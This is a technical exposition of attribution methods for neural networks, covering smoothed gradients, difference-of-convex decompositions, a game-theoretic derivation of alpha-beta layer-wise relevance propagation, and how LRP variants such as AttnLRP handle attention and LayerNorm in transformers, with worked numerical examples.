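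One defence is to smooth the gates. *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame* (2019) keeps the trained network unchanged but calculates the explanation from a copy with Softplus in place of ReLU. This made explanations considerably harder to manipulate. An attacker who knows about the smoothing can still target the smoothed explanation, though with less success. SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of an input, gave comparable protection but required much more computation. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* instead trains the network with Softplus and other techniques that reduce the curvature of its function.

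The Stopping Game can also represent these smoothed gradients. In the Softplus version of the original game, a player gets a bonus for unpredictability, which leads them to continue with probability 1/(1 + e^(−z/τ)) at a neuron with weighted input z. This probability is the slope of the Softplus function at z. Replacing gᵢ with this probability in the recursion therefore gives the chain rule for a Softplus network, and the difference between the two measures is again the gradient.

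With τ = 0.1 at (1.5, 0.5), Min continues at h2− half of the time, while Max almost always continues at f+ and h1+. Rounded, the measures are 6 and 0.5 at x1, and 0 and 2.5 at x2. The gradient is (5.5, −2.5), halfway between the two ReLU gradients, and it changes gradually as the input crosses the boundary. The slope of Softplus changes at a rate of at most 1/(4τ), so a higher temperature makes the gradient steadier, but it also makes the smoothed network differ more from the original.

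*Playing the Network Backward* thus reinterprets the defence as a change to the players' policies, but it does not derive stronger protection and leaves open whether the trajectory distribution could provide it. The separate measures also lose some of their meaning, because the probability of continuing now depends on the two parts of the decomposition and only the difference between the measures is a derivative.

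The argument does not cover every smooth activation function. A player who chooses between stopping and continuing, with any bonus for mixing the two, receives the largest of a set of linear functions of z. This maximum is always convex, meaning its graph never bends downwards. GELU, a common activation function in transformers, is not convex, so no such bonus can reproduce it. *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks* (Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń, 2025) instead describes an optional refinement of its gradient-based method that softens the gates only when calculating the explanation and leaves the forward pass unchanged.

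### Closed neurons and the difference of convex functions

The Stopping Decomposition discards both parts of a neuron's weighted input when the gate is closed. Zimmermann and Loho (2026), in *Hidden Monotonicity*, keep some of that information. They use the same formulas for zᵢ⁺ and zᵢ⁻ but base the gate on the identity:

ReLU(a − b) = max(a, b) − b

A neuron then passes on max(zᵢ⁺, zᵢ⁻) as its supporting part and zᵢ⁻ as its opposing part. If the gate is open, these are the same values as in the Stopping Decomposition. If it is closed, both parts are zᵢ⁻, whereas in the Stopping Decomposition both are zero.

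At (1, 0) the weighted input of h2 splits into 1 and 2, so the gate is closed and the neuron passes on 2 and 2. Each of these reaches one part of the output:

| Input | Stopping Decomposition | Zimmermann and Loho's decomposition | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 2) | 14 − 8 | 14 − 8 | 6 |
| (1, 0) | 6 − 0 | 8 − 2 | 6 |

In their version, the whole network is f = g − h, where g and h are both convex (a difference-of-convex decomposition). Both functions are also monotone, meaning that raising either part of any input never lowers them. Zimmermann and Loho take the decomposition from earlier work on optimisation and regression, and contribute the techniques that make it usable for attribution.

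The two parts of the Stopping Decomposition are monotone within each linear region but not convex, and they can jump at a boundary between regions. At (1.5, 0.5), they are 9 and 1 if Min stops at h2− and 11 and 3 if Min continues, and the output is 8 in both cases. In the difference-of-convex version, g and h are 11 and 3 at that point and change continuously on both sides.

The drawback of convexity is that it includes routes the network is not currently using. Zimmermann and Loho prove that the derivatives of g with respect to the two parts of an input always add up to the sum of the absolute weights of all routes to that input, open or closed. In the example, this total is 7 for x1 and 3 for x2 at every point. The two measures in the Stopping Game have the same totals at (2, 2), where every gate is open, but at (1, 0) the totals fall to 6 and 2 because the routes through h2 no longer count.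 The Stopping Game therefore more closely reflects which gates are open for a particular prediction.

In a deep network the fixed total becomes very large. Zimmermann and Loho counter this by subtracting a fraction α of that total at each layer of the backward pass. Setting α = 0 leaves the derivatives of the split network unchanged, and setting α = 0.5 reduces them to a multiple of the ordinary gradient.

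In tests on VGG16, an image classifier, the highest-scoring pixel in gradient maps from a late layer lay on the object in the picture 90% of the time at α = 0.5, 96% at α = 0.35 and 40% at α = 0. The rate for random maps was 46%. Information from closed neurons thus helped to locate objects once most of the fixed total had been subtracted, but with no subtraction the maps did worse than random maps. Locating an object is a limited test, however, because a classifier may also rely on the background.

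## Computing layer-wise relevance as a game with mixed strategies

In the Stopping Game, chance picks the next neuron based only on the size of the connecting weight, regardless of the neuron's output. Layer-wise relevance propagation also takes the outputs into account, so it needs a different game, which *Playing the Network Backward* calls the Routing Game. Its players choose the next neuron themselves, and at equilibrium they choose at random.

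### From conservation to the αβ rule

*On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced LRP as a set of constraints rather than a single algorithm. Relevance flows backward from the output. Each neuron's relevance is the sum of what it receives, and the neuron passes all of it back to the neurons or inputs that feed it.

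Many procedures satisfy these constraints, including some poor ones. Suppose two inputs contribute 8 and −2 to an output of 6. Dividing the 6 in proportion to the absolute values gives them relevances of 4.8 and 1.2. These sum to 6, but the input that lowered the output receives positive relevance. Bach and colleagues give a counterexample of this kind and prefer to divide relevance by signed contributions.

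Let cᵢⱼ = wᵢⱼ·yⱼ be the contribution of an earlier neuron j to neuron i, with xⱼ in place of yⱼ if j is an input. The basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation sends the fraction cᵢⱼ/zᵢ of neuron i's relevance to neuron j. In the example network at (2, 2), h1 receives 8 and h2 receives −2. In the next step, x1 receives 10, x2 receives −6 and the bias of h2 receives 2. Each input's relevance is the sum of its route amounts from the start, which equals the gradient times the input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) notes the same resemblance for ReLU networks in general.

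The basic rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel. A neuron with contributions of 100 and −99 would pass on 100 times its relevance to one input and −99 times to the other. Bach and colleagues offer two remedies. One moves the denominator away from zero by a small number ε, called the stabiliser, which absorbs some of the relevance. The other divides supporting and opposing contributions by separate totals, so that they can't cancel in a denominator. Current software often combines the two, and *Playing the Network Backward* uses this combined αβ rule:

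Rⱼ = Σᵢ (α·cᵢⱼ⁺/(Sᵢ⁺ + ε) − β·cᵢⱼ⁻/(Sᵢ⁻ + ε))·Rᵢ

Here Sᵢ⁺ = bᵢ⁺ + Σₖ cᵢₖ⁺ is the total support for neuron i and Sᵢ⁻ = bᵢ⁻ + Σₖ cᵢₖ⁻ is the total opposition, and 0/0 counts as 0. The biases also receive a share of the relevance, which does not propagate further.

The weights satisfy α − β = 1, so that when ε = 0, a neuron with both support and opposition passes on exactly the relevance it received. Bach and colleagues wrote the condition as α + β = 1 because their β has the opposite sign. The setting now written as α = 2, β = 1 is α = 2, β = −1 in their notation. Their example, α = β = ½, would give positive relevance to opposing contributions, which the modern requirement β ≥ 0 rules out.

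### Rules that follow only the support

With α = 1 and β = 0, relevance goes only to supporting contributions. Two other lines of work arrived at this case.

One of them starts from Taylor decomposition, which picks a reference point where the function is zero and credits each input with its change from that point multiplied by the slope. Good reference points are hard to find for a whole network, and Bach and colleagues warn that the nearest one may look the same as the original image. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) replaces the single decomposition with a simple one for each neuron. At the output neuron of the example, shrinking only the supporting input, h1, from 4 to 1 brings the output to zero, since 2·1 − 2 = 0. Multiplying this change of 3 by the weight of 2 gives all 6 to h1 and nothing to h2. *Resilience of Bayesian Layer-Wise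 Explanations under Adversarial Attacks* (2021) points out that this derivation justifies the αβ rule only at α = 1 and β = 0.

*Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2016) starts from models of human visual attention. Its method sends a random walk from the output towards the inputs. At each neuron, the walk moves to an earlier neuron with a probability proportional to the earlier neuron's output times the connecting weight, and it never crosses a negative weight. A neuron's credit is its expected number of visits. In the example, the walk always goes from f to h1 to x1, so x1 receives one visit and x2 none. Multiplying these counts by the network's output gives relevances of 6 and 0. The method leaves biases out of its probabilities, so it matches the αβ rule exactly only if no neuron has a positive bias.

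Zhang and colleagues found that support alone can be too unspecific. In a picture with a zebra and an elephant, their map for "elephant" also highlighted the zebra. They added a second walk from an imaginary "non-elephant" output, whose weights are the negatives of the original ones, and subtracted its map from the first. In the example, the second walk would go from f to h2 and then to x1 or x2 with equal probability, so the difference is ½ for x1 and −½ for x2. This correction includes opposition only at the output layer, and the published method then sets negative values to zero. The Routing Game includes opposition at every layer by giving the walk a second player.

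### The rules of the Routing Game

Besides its Max and Min states, now called activation states, each neuron has routing states for two streams. The supporting stream contains the positive contributions and the opposing stream the negative ones. A game proceeds as follows:

1. Play starts at the output neuron with Max to move. The player in turn stops or continues.
2. If the player continues, chance selects one of the neuron's two streams, each with probability ½. The player keeps the turn in the supporting stream and passes it to the opponent in the opposing stream.
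3. The player who now has the turn chooses an earlier neuron from that stream. The neuron's bias is also available if it has the right sign, and so is an exit. Choosing the bias or the exit ends the game.
4. Moving to an earlier neuron pays the logarithm of the absolute weight. The bias pays the logarithm of its absolute value, the exit pays log ε, and an input pays the logarithm of its absolute contribution.
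5. The player may randomise in step 3 and, as in the Softplus game, receives a bonus of τ times the entropy of the choice.

The logarithms turn the product of the weights along a route into a sum, which matches how payoffs add up along a trajectory. Since log 0 is minus infinity, no player moves to a neuron that contributes nothing if there is an alternative.

### Why players choose in proportion to contributions

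At τ = 1, the value of an activation state to the player whose turn it is equals the logarithm of the neuron's output. The proof again goes from the inputs to the output. If the claim holds for an earlier neuron j, then moving from neuron i to j has value log |wᵢⱼ| + log yⱼ, which is the logarithm of j's absolute contribution to i.

Let c₁, c₂ and so on be the absolute contributions in one stream, with the bias and ε among them. A player who chooses option j with probability pⱼ can expect:

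Σⱼ pⱼ·log cⱼ − Σⱼ pⱼ·log pⱼ = Σⱼ pⱼ·log(cⱼ/pⱼ)

The logarithm is a concave function, so this average is at most log Σⱼ cⱼ. It reaches that limit when all the ratios cⱼ/pⱼ are equal, which means:

pⱼ = cⱼ / Σₖ cₖ

The best mixed strategy is therefore to follow each contribution with probability proportional to its size, and the value of the stream is the logarithm of the contributions' sum. In the supporting stream of h2, x1 and x2 contribute 2 each. Min chooses each half of the time and gets an expected payoff of log 2 plus an entropy bonus of log 2, for a total of log 4. Without the bonus, Min could get at most log 2, and the game would not add up contributions as a neuron does.

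Back at the activation state, the game converts the two stream values from logarithms to ordinary amounts and counts the opponent's gain as a loss. A discount of 2 cancels the probability of ½. Continuing is then worth (Sᵢ⁺ + ε) − (Sᵢ⁻ + ε) = zᵢ, in which ε drops out. The player continues if zᵢ is positive, and the value is log zᵢ = log yᵢ, which completes the step. For the example with ε = 0:

| Neuron | Supporting stream | Opposing stream | Value to the player in turn |
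|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | log 6 | log 2 | log (6 − 2) = log 4 |
| h2 | log (2 + 2) = log 4 | log 2 | log (4 − 2) = log 2 |
| f | log 8 | log 2 | log (8 − 2) = log 6 |

The output values here are 8 and 2, compared with 14 and 8 in the Stopping Decomposition, because each neuron here subtracts opposition from support before the next layer uses the result.

The switch between logarithms and ordinary amounts makes this game less natural than the Stopping Game. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges that a network's architecture does not determine a unique game and that other games might give other insights. The Routing Game is one way to represent αβ-LRP, but its existence is not evidence that αβ-LRP divides credit correctly.

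### From mixed strategies to relevance

We compute relevance by weighting each trajectory according to the streams it enters, with a discount of 2α for a supporting stream and 2β for an opposing one. The players use a separate factor of 2 to value their options, so α and β determine how much each trajectory counts but not how often it occurs. The Stopping Game used the same discounts to value options and to weight trajectories.

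The recovery theorem applies to a ReLU network with a positive output. At τ = 1 and for any ε, the αβ-LRP relevance of neuron or input j is the output times the difference between its two occupation measures:

Rⱼ = f(x)·(Γ(j+) − Γ(j−))

For the proof, let pᵢ⁺(j) and pᵢ⁻(j) be the probabilities of choosing j in the supporting and opposing streams of neuron i. Play can arrive at j with Max to move in two ways. Either Max had the turn at neuron i and kept it, or Min had the turn and passed it to Max:

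Γ(j+) = Σᵢ (½·2α·pᵢ⁺(j)·Γ(i+) + ½·2β·pᵢ⁻(j)·Γ(i−))

The equation for Γ(j−) is the same with Γ(i+) and Γ(i−) exchanged. Subtracting it and writing D(i) for Γ(i+) − Γ(i−) gives:

D(j) = Σᵢ (α·pᵢ⁺(j) − β·pᵢ⁻(j))·D(i)

The equilibrium probabilities are pᵢ⁺(j) = cᵢⱼ⁺/(Sᵢ⁺ + ε) and pᵢ⁻(j) = cᵢⱼ⁻/(Sᵢ⁻ + ε). Substituting them gives the αβ rule with D in place of R. At the output neuron, D is 1 and R is f(x), so R = f(x)·D in every layer.

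*Playing the Network Backward* presents this as the solution to a problem that work on Deep Taylor decomposition had left open, which was to find a mathematical model of the αβ rule beyond the case α = 1, β = 0.

### The relevance of the example's inputs

With α = 2, β = 1 and ε = 0, the rule starts from the output of 6. Neuron h1 is the only neuron that supports f, so it receives 2·6 = 12. The only neuron that opposes f is h2, which receives −1·6 = −6.

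Next, h1 passes 2·12 = 24 to x1, its only support, and −12 to x2, its only opposition. The two inputs support h2 equally, so each receives 2·½·(−6) = −6. The bias opposes h2 and receives −1·(−6) = 6. The totals are 18 for x1, −18 for x2 and 6 for the bias, which add up to 6.

The game gives the same figures. Play enters the supporting stream of f with probability ½ and a discount of 4, which gives h1+ a measure of 2. It enters the opposing stream with probability ½ and a discount of 2, which gives h2− a measure of 1. Continuing in this way, with the measures for α = 1 and β = 0 alongside:

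| | Max, Min (α = 2, β = 1) | Relevance | Max, Min (α = 1, β = 0) | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 2, 0 | 12 | 1, 0 | 6 |
| h2 | 0, 1 | −6 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| x1 | 4, 1 | 18 | 1, 0 | 6 |
| x2 | 0, 3 | −18 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| bias of h2 | 1, 0 | 6 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The basic rule gave 10, −6 and 2 for the last three rows. All three versions add up to 6, so we can't use the total to choose between them.

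Skip connections need another convention. In the Routing Game, play moves from a sum to each of its two summands with probability ½, so each receives half the relevance regardless of its size. If a skip connection adds x2 to the example's output, the total is 8, and the original network and the skip connection receive 4 each, although they contribute 6 and 2. Unequal probabilities would change the relevance, although they did not affect the gradient in the Stopping Game.

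### Exact settings and deformations

*Playing the Network Backward* makes several features of the game adjustable. The recovery theorem holds for every value of the settings that keep the method within αβ-LRP. Other settings change the method, and the theorem holds only when these are at their defaults.

| Setting | Default | What it changes | Covered by the theorem |
|---|---|---|---|
| α and β | 2 and 1 | weight of the two streams | always |
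| ε | 0.5 | payoff of the exit | always |
| temperature τ | 1 | how evenly players spread their choices | only at 1 |
| risk aversion λ | 0 | the value players see when deciding whether to stop | only at 0 |
| smoothed gate | off | whether players stop at random | only when off |

Even the defaults are not always exact in practice. For the image classifier ResNet-50, the accompanying software uses other rules for average pooling and batch normalisation.

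### Choosing α and β

*Interpreting the Predictions of Complex ML Models by Layer-wise Relevance Propagation* (2016) recommends α = 2, β = 1 for its sharp heatmaps, while the Taylor derivation supports α = 1, β = 0. With β = 0, however, parts of a network that only opposed the output may receive no relevance. For this reason, *ECQx* (2021), which uses relevance to decide which weights of a network to compress, sets β = 1 in convolutional layers. In the example, x2 receives zero relevance with β = 0, yet replacing x2 with 0 would double the output.

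A positive β creates problems of its own. The rule divides each stream by its own total, so the size of the opposition relative to the support has no influence. The neuron h2 contributes −2 to the output and receives −6, and it would receive −β times the output even if it contributed almost nothing. When it contributes exactly nothing, it receives 0. Relevance therefore jumps where a gate closes:

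| Near (1.5, 0.5), output close to 8 | x1 | x2 | bias of h2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gate of h2 just open | 20 | −20 | 8 | 8 |
| gate of h2 closed | 32 | −16 | 0 | 16 |

When the gate is closed, the total is twice the output, because f has positive contributions weighted by 2 and no negative contributions to offset them. *Explainability Techniques for Graph Convolutional Networks* (2019) found the αβ rule with a nonzero β quite unstable when inputs or weights contained zeros, and switched to a rule with only a stabiliser. A likely cause is that zeros more often leave a unit with no positive or no negative contributions.

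Large amounts of relevance can also build up in deep networks. A neuron with both kinds of contribution passes on α times its relevance as support and −β times as opposition, so the total absolute relevance grows by a factor of α + β. With α = 2 and β = 1, the total in the example grows from 6 to 18 to 54 in two steps, before amounts of opposite sign cancel at the inputs. After ten such layers, the total would be 59,049 times the output. With β = 0, the factor is 1 and the total does not grow.

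### The stabiliser as an exit

ε is the weight of the option to leave the game. A player leaves a stream with total contribution S with probability ε/(S + ε), and the relevance on that trajectory goes to no input. At ε = 0.5, Max leaves the supporting stream of f (total 8) about 6% of the time, and Min leaves the opposing stream (total 2) 20% of the time. The exit therefore removes a larger share of the relevance from streams with weak evidence.

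It also reduces the jump in relevance when a gate closes. If h2 contributes only −0.01 to the output, Min leaves the opposing stream 98% of the time, and h2 receives about −2% of the output instead of −100%. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* describes a similar effect for the plain ε rule, where a relatively large ε of 0.1 reduced relevance through neurons with small weighted inputs and made the explanation smoother.

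The drawback is that the relevance no longer adds up to the correct total. With ε = 0.5, the example gives 16.6 for x1, −13.3 for x2 and 3.8 for the bias, which sum to 7.1 instead of 6. The total rises because the exits remove more negative relevance than positive. The right size of ε also depends on the scale of the network. A value of 0.5 hardly affects a stream with a total of 100, but it absorbs 91% of the relevance in a stream with a total of 0.05.

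### Temperature and why it applies only locally

Temperature controls how strongly players favour large contributions. For a general τ the best mixed strategy is:

pⱼ = cⱼ^(1/τ) / Σₖ cₖ^(1/τ)

Suppose two neurons contribute 8 and 2 to the same stream:

| Temperature | Contribution of 8 | Contribution of 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.94 | 0.06 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.33 |

A low temperature concentrates relevance on the dominant routes, which makes a heatmap easier to read but can hide secondary evidence that the network used. A high temperature shows more of the wider context. As it rises further, the choice depends less on how much each neuron contributed and more on which connections exist, so the map increasingly reflects the architecture. In the example at (2, 2), temperature has no effect when ε = 0, because the only choice is between two equal contributions.

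The game has an equilibrium at every positive temperature, but using the same τ throughout doesn't guarantee that it explains the original network, because the entropy bonus also affects the values. At τ = 0.5, the supporting stream of h2 would be worth ½·log(2² + 2²) = log 2.83 instead of log 4. The value of h2 would then correspond to an output of 0.83 instead of 2, and the value of the whole game to an output of 7.17. At τ = 2, the value of the whole game would correspond to an output of 2.

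*Playing the Network Backward* therefore changes the temperature τ only in the choice at each routing state. The players, which the paper calls myopic, still value later states as if τ were 1, so those values remain equal to the network's actual outputs. The probabilities are no longer an equilibrium of the game with τ = 1, and there is no theorem about what the resulting attribution represents.

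The software applies temperature to the contributions but not to ε, so lowering the temperature can remove relevance as well as concentrate it. For example, if a stream has a single contribution of 0.1 and ε is also 0.1, the player leaves half of the time at τ = 1. At τ = 0.5, the contribution counts as 0.01 and the player leaves 91% of the time.

### Risk aversion and smoothed gates

A neuron may be open only because of small details in the input that noise could change. Risk aversion removes such neurons from the explanation. An extra forward pass, with some noise assumed in every input, estimates the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each neuron's weighted input. At an activation state, the player continues only if μ + λ·σ is positive, where λ is zero or negative. With λ = −1 and μ = 2, for example, the player continues if σ is 0.5 but stops if σ is 3. The choices at routing states stay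 the same.

The network does not adjust for noise in this way, so the explanation may leave out neurons that produced the output. If λ is too low, it may leave out everything. In the example, if the noise in each input has a standard deviation of 1 and we treat the two middle neurons as independent, the weighted input of f has a mean of about 6.3 and a standard deviation of about 6.1. Max then continues at f when λ = −1 but stops when λ = −1.1, in which case every input receives 0.

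The smoothed gate replaces this abrupt decision with a probability Φ(μ/σ + λ) of continuing, where Φ(t) is the chance that a standard normal variable is below t. A player would behave this way if they saw the payoff with random noise added and continued whenever it looked positive. With λ = 0, a neuron whose mean is twice its standard deviation keeps 98% of its relevance, and one with a mean of zero keeps half.

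In the Stopping Game, chance can move the player to a closed neuron, and a smoothed gate may let the player continue through it, so inputs behind closed gates can receive credit. In the Routing Game, a closed neuron contributes 0 and no player moves there, so smoothing can only reduce the relevance of open neurons. With σ = 1 and λ = 0, the smoothed Stopping Game gives the exact gradient of a network whose ReLUs have been averaged over random noise. For an ordinary ReLU network, *Playing the Network Backward* offers smoothing as an option but does not claim that it is exact.

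The paper advises starting from the defaults and varying the temperature first, because this adds almost no computing time, while risk aversion and smoothed gates both need the extra pass.

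## Handling attention and normalisation in transformers

The Stopping Game and the Routing Game both assume that a network's weights are the same for every input. But transformers, the networks behind current language models and many image classifiers, calculate some of their weights from the input. A transformer receives a sequence of tokens, which are pieces of text or patches of an image, and represents each token as a list of numbers. It then changes these lists with several operations that the proofs for ReLU networks don't cover.

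### Where the ReLU argument fails

Attention moves information between tokens. An attention head multiplies each token's numbers by learned weights to produce a query, a key and a value. The score eₖ of token k is the product of its key with the query of the token being updated, divided by a constant. The softmax function turns the scores into positive attention weights that sum to 1, and the head outputs the weighted sum of the values:

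Aₖ = exp(eₖ) / Σₘ exp(eₘ)

output = Σₖ Aₖ·vₖ

Suppose a head attends to two tokens with weights 0.75 and 0.25, and their values are 1 and 5. In a real transformer, each value is a list of numbers, but one number is enough here. The output is 0.75·1 + 0.25·5 = 2.

In a ReLU network, the gradient times the input sums to the whole output, apart from the contribution of the biases. This fails for attention because the attention weights also depend on the input. In *XAI for Transformers*, Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022) traced the error to the covariance between the scores and the values. This covariance is added to the total twice, because each score is the product of a query and a key, and both get full credit for it. If the scores in the example are log 3 and 0, the covariance is 0.75·log 3·(1 − 2) = −0.82, and in a head without biases the total relevance falls from 2 to 0.35.

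LayerNorm keeps the numbers in a transformer on a similar scale. It subtracts the mean of a token's numbers and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 3) becomes (−1, 1). Doubling the input to (2, 6) gives almost exactly the same result. Because scaling the input has almost no effect, the gradient times the input sums to almost zero, and nearly all the relevance disappears. The small remainder comes from a constant that LayerNorm adds to the variance to avoid dividing by zero. With a variance of 1 and a typical constant of 10⁻⁶, about a millionth of the relevance remains.

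Many transformers use GELU instead of ReLU. GELU multiplies its input z by Φ(z), the same normal probability used in the smoothed gates of the Routing Game, so its gate opens gradually. At z = 1 the output is 0.84 but the slope is 1.08, so the gradient times the input overstates the output by 29%.

These errors can be large in practice. For a transformer that classified handwritten digits, Ali and colleagues found that gradient-times-input totals were almost anticorrelated with the outputs they were supposed to explain.

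### Routing through frozen attention

*Playing the Network Backward* avoids these problems by explaining a partly frozen copy of the network. After an ordinary forward pass, it treats the attention weights, the mean and standard deviation in each LayerNorm, and the GELU gates as constants, which doesn't change the network's prediction. A GELU neuron with z = 1 becomes a multiplication by 0.84, and the head in the example becomes a sum with fixed weights of 0.75 and 0.25.

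In the Routing Game, a player at the output of an attention head chooses which token to move to. An auxiliary player, called the oracle, supplies the attention weights as a reference policy. The player in turn receives the logarithm of the chosen token's value and pays a penalty for departing from the reference. With π(k) as the probability of choosing token k, the objective is to maximise:

Σₖ π(k)·log vₖ − Σₖ π(k)·log(π(k)/Aₖ)

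The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and positive otherwise. Combining the logarithms gives Σₖ π(k)·log(Aₖ·vₖ/π(k)). This is the expression that players maximised in the ordinary Routing Game, with Aₖ·vₖ as the contribution of token k. The solution therefore has the same form:

π(k) = Aₖ·vₖ / Σₘ Aₘ·vₘ

In the example, the contributions are 0.75 and 1.25, so the routing probabilities are 0.75/2 = 0.375 and 1.25/2 = 0.625. Two other policies do worse:

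| Policy | Probabilities | Expected payoff | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy the attention weights | 0.75, 0.25 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Always choose the second token | 0, 1 | 1.61 | 1.39 | 0.22 |
| Best policy | 0.375, 0.625 | 1.01 | 0.31 | 0.69 |

The best total is log 2, the logarithm of the head's output. The first token gets three times as much attention as the second, but the second gets more relevance because its value is five times as large.

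In practice, a token's value usually combines supporting and opposing contributions, which the game keeps in separate streams. Suppose the second token's value of 5 is made up of 7 in support and 2 in opposition. The supporting stream contains 0.75·1 = 0.75 from the first token and 0.25·7 = 1.75 from the second, so the tokens' probabilities in that stream are 0.3 and 0.7. The opposing stream contains only 0.25·2 = 0.5 from the second token. With α = 2 and β = 1, an output relevance of 2 gives the first token 4·0.3 = 1.2 and the second 4·0.7 − 2 = 0.8.

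This calculation treats the attention weights and the weights that produce the values as a single step, so α and β apply once. Applying the αβ rule to the two steps separately would give 3 and 2.5, a total of 5.5 instead of 2. *Playing the Network Backward* uses the single-step version and proves that its occupation measures give exactly the αβ-LRP relevance of the frozen attention block.

The oracle's policy of choosing tokens with the softmax probabilities is also the optimal strategy in a game where the player receives the score eₖ for choosing token k, plus an entropy bonus. But the oracle acts only in the forward pass. Trajectories never visit its states, so the queries and keys receive no relevance.

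An optional setting makes the attention policy risk-averse. It multiplies each attention weight by exp(λ·s), where s estimates how strongly noise affects the token and λ is zero or negative, then rescales the weights to sum to 1. With λ = −1, s = 1 for the first token and s = 0 for the second, the weights change from 0.75 and 0.25 to 0.52 and 0.48. The routing probabilities become 0.18 and 0.82. The version of the game that best located objects in images used λ = −10, so its maps don't reflect the attention weights that produced the prediction.

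### What frozen attention leaves out

The frozen network shows which values produced a head's output, given where the head attended, but not why it attended there. Exchanging the two attention weights in the example would double the output from 2 to 4, but the relevance does not reflect this dependence. *Playing the Network Backward* presents the restriction as an assumption about which question to ask and makes no claim about relevance through queries and keys.

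The omission matters most when a word's main role is to direct attention. Suppose a language model reads "Anna lives in Oslo. Ben lives in Rome. Where does Anna live?" and a head copies "Oslo" into the answer. The value path credits "Oslo". The "Anna" in the question helped the head choose between the cities but gets no credit for that through the query, though it may still receive relevance through the values of other heads. Replacing it with "Ben" would change the correct answer, so a removal test could detect an influence that this explanation misses.

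### Other rules for transformers

Ali and colleagues introduced the frozen-attention approach to LRP for transformers under the name conservative propagation. Their method freezes the attention weights and the standard deviation in LayerNorm, but not the mean. The Routing Game freezes the mean as well, which changes how much credit each input receives. For example, suppose LayerNorm turns (1, 3) into (−1, 1). If the mean is not frozen, the first output is x1 − (x1 + x2)/2, so x1 contributes 0.5 and x2 contributes −1.5. If the mean is frozen at 2, the first output is x1 − 2, so x1 contributes 1, x2 contributes nothing, and the remaining −2 acts as a bias.

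Conservative propagation is easy to program because it only requires blocking the gradient at the frozen terms and calculating gradient times input. Ali and colleagues tested it on a sentiment classifier by starting with a blank sentence and restoring the most relevant words first. They measured the area under the curve of the model's confidence in the correct class, where higher is better. On the SST-2 film reviews, plain gradient times input scored 0.847, compared with 0.855 with only attention frozen, 0.907 with only LayerNorm frozen and 0.908 with both, so most of the improvement came from freezing LayerNorm. On the longer IMDB reviews, freezing attention alone lowered the score from 0.920 to 0.911, while freezing both raised it to 0.939.

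Achtibat, Vakilzadeh Hatefi and colleagues (2024), in *AttnLRP*, object to stopping relevance at the softmax. Their method, also called AttnLRP, divides the relevance of each product Aₖ·vₖ equally between the attention weight and the value. This is also how the Shapley value divides a product of two factors when the baseline is zero. In the example, the values receive 0.375 and 0.625, and so do the attention weights. A separate rule then takes relevance through the softmax, where Rₖ is the relevance of attention weight k:

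relevance of score k = eₖ·(Rₖ − Aₖ·Σₘ Rₘ)

With scores of log 3 and 0, the first receives a relevance of log 3·(0.375 − 0.75) = −0.41 and the second receives 0. The rest of the relevance goes to a hidden bias term. Achtibat and colleagues argue that softmax should have such a term because its outputs are positive even when every score is zero.

Adding the same number to every score leaves the attention weights unchanged but changes how AttnLRP's rule divides the relevance. If the scores were 0 and −log 3 instead, the attention weights would still be 0.75 and 0.25, but the −0.41 would go to the second score. AttnLRP thus gives some explanation of why a head attended where it did, but that explanation depends partly on a shift in the scores that has no effect on the output.

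*DAVE* (Wróbel, Gairola and colleagues, 2026) also freezes attention, but for a different reason. It splits each layer's gradient into the effect of the layer's current weights and the effect of changes in those weights, then discards the second part because it can amplify tiny changes in the input. It computes the remaining part on 50 noisy copies of the image, each slightly rotated and shifted and some mirrored, maps the results back to the original position, and averages them. This suppresses grid patterns that come from cutting the image into patches. The Routing Game offers a similar option without the noise. Text has no obvious counterpart to a small rotation, so averaging over rotated copies is specific to images.

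| Method | Attention weights | LayerNorm | GELU | Relevance for queries and keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conservative propagation | frozen | standard deviation frozen | ordinary gradient | no |
| AttnLRP | receive half of each product | standard deviation frozen | passes on all relevance | yes |
| DAVE | frozen | standard deviation frozen | gate frozen | no |
| Routing Game | frozen | mean and standard deviation frozen | gate frozen | no |

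For GELU, passing on all the relevance has the same effect as freezing the gate. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that early implementations of conservative propagation used LRP rules only inside the attention blocks, leaving out the layers between them.

Transformers also need information about token order, which they get from a positional encoding. *Revisiting LRP* argues that existing LRP methods for transformers ignore the relevance of this encoding, which violates conservation and loses information about the role of position.

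### Uses in language models

Achtibat and colleagues compared AttnLRP with conservative propagation on several older language models. For LLaMa 2-7b, they replaced tokens from most to least relevant and from least to most relevant, and measured the area between the two confidence curves. A larger area means the explanation better separated important from unimportant tokens. For question answering, they checked how often the most relevant token lay inside the correct answer in the text.

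| Test | Conservative propagation | AttnLRP |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMa 2-7b, film reviews (area) | 1.72 | 2.50 |
| LLaMa 2-7b, next word on Wikipedia (area) | 7.85 | 10.93 |
| Mixtral 8x7b, question answering (top token) | 50% | 96% |
| Flan-T5-XL, question answering (top token) | 91% | 94% |

The gap was widest for Mixtral, which uses another softmax to choose among specialised subnetworks. This supports handling such operations explicitly, although AttnLRP wasn't best on every measure. On Mixtral, explanations from a method that suppresses attention to individual tokens overlapped more with the correct answers (0.83 against 0.72). The question-answering tests assume that a model relies only on the words of the answer, which Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge is not entirely accurate.

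LRP can also find neurons to intervene on. In the small language model Phi-1.5, Achtibat and colleagues looked for neurons relevant to the prediction that ice bears live in the "Arctic" and found one that responded to text about cold. Switching it off and strongly activating another neuron, associated with sweets, made the model continue the sentence with a candy store. The two changes together altered the output, but a few chosen prompts don't establish how reliably the method finds such neurons. Labelling neurons and steering text generation are among the listed uses of LXT, the software library for AttnLRP.

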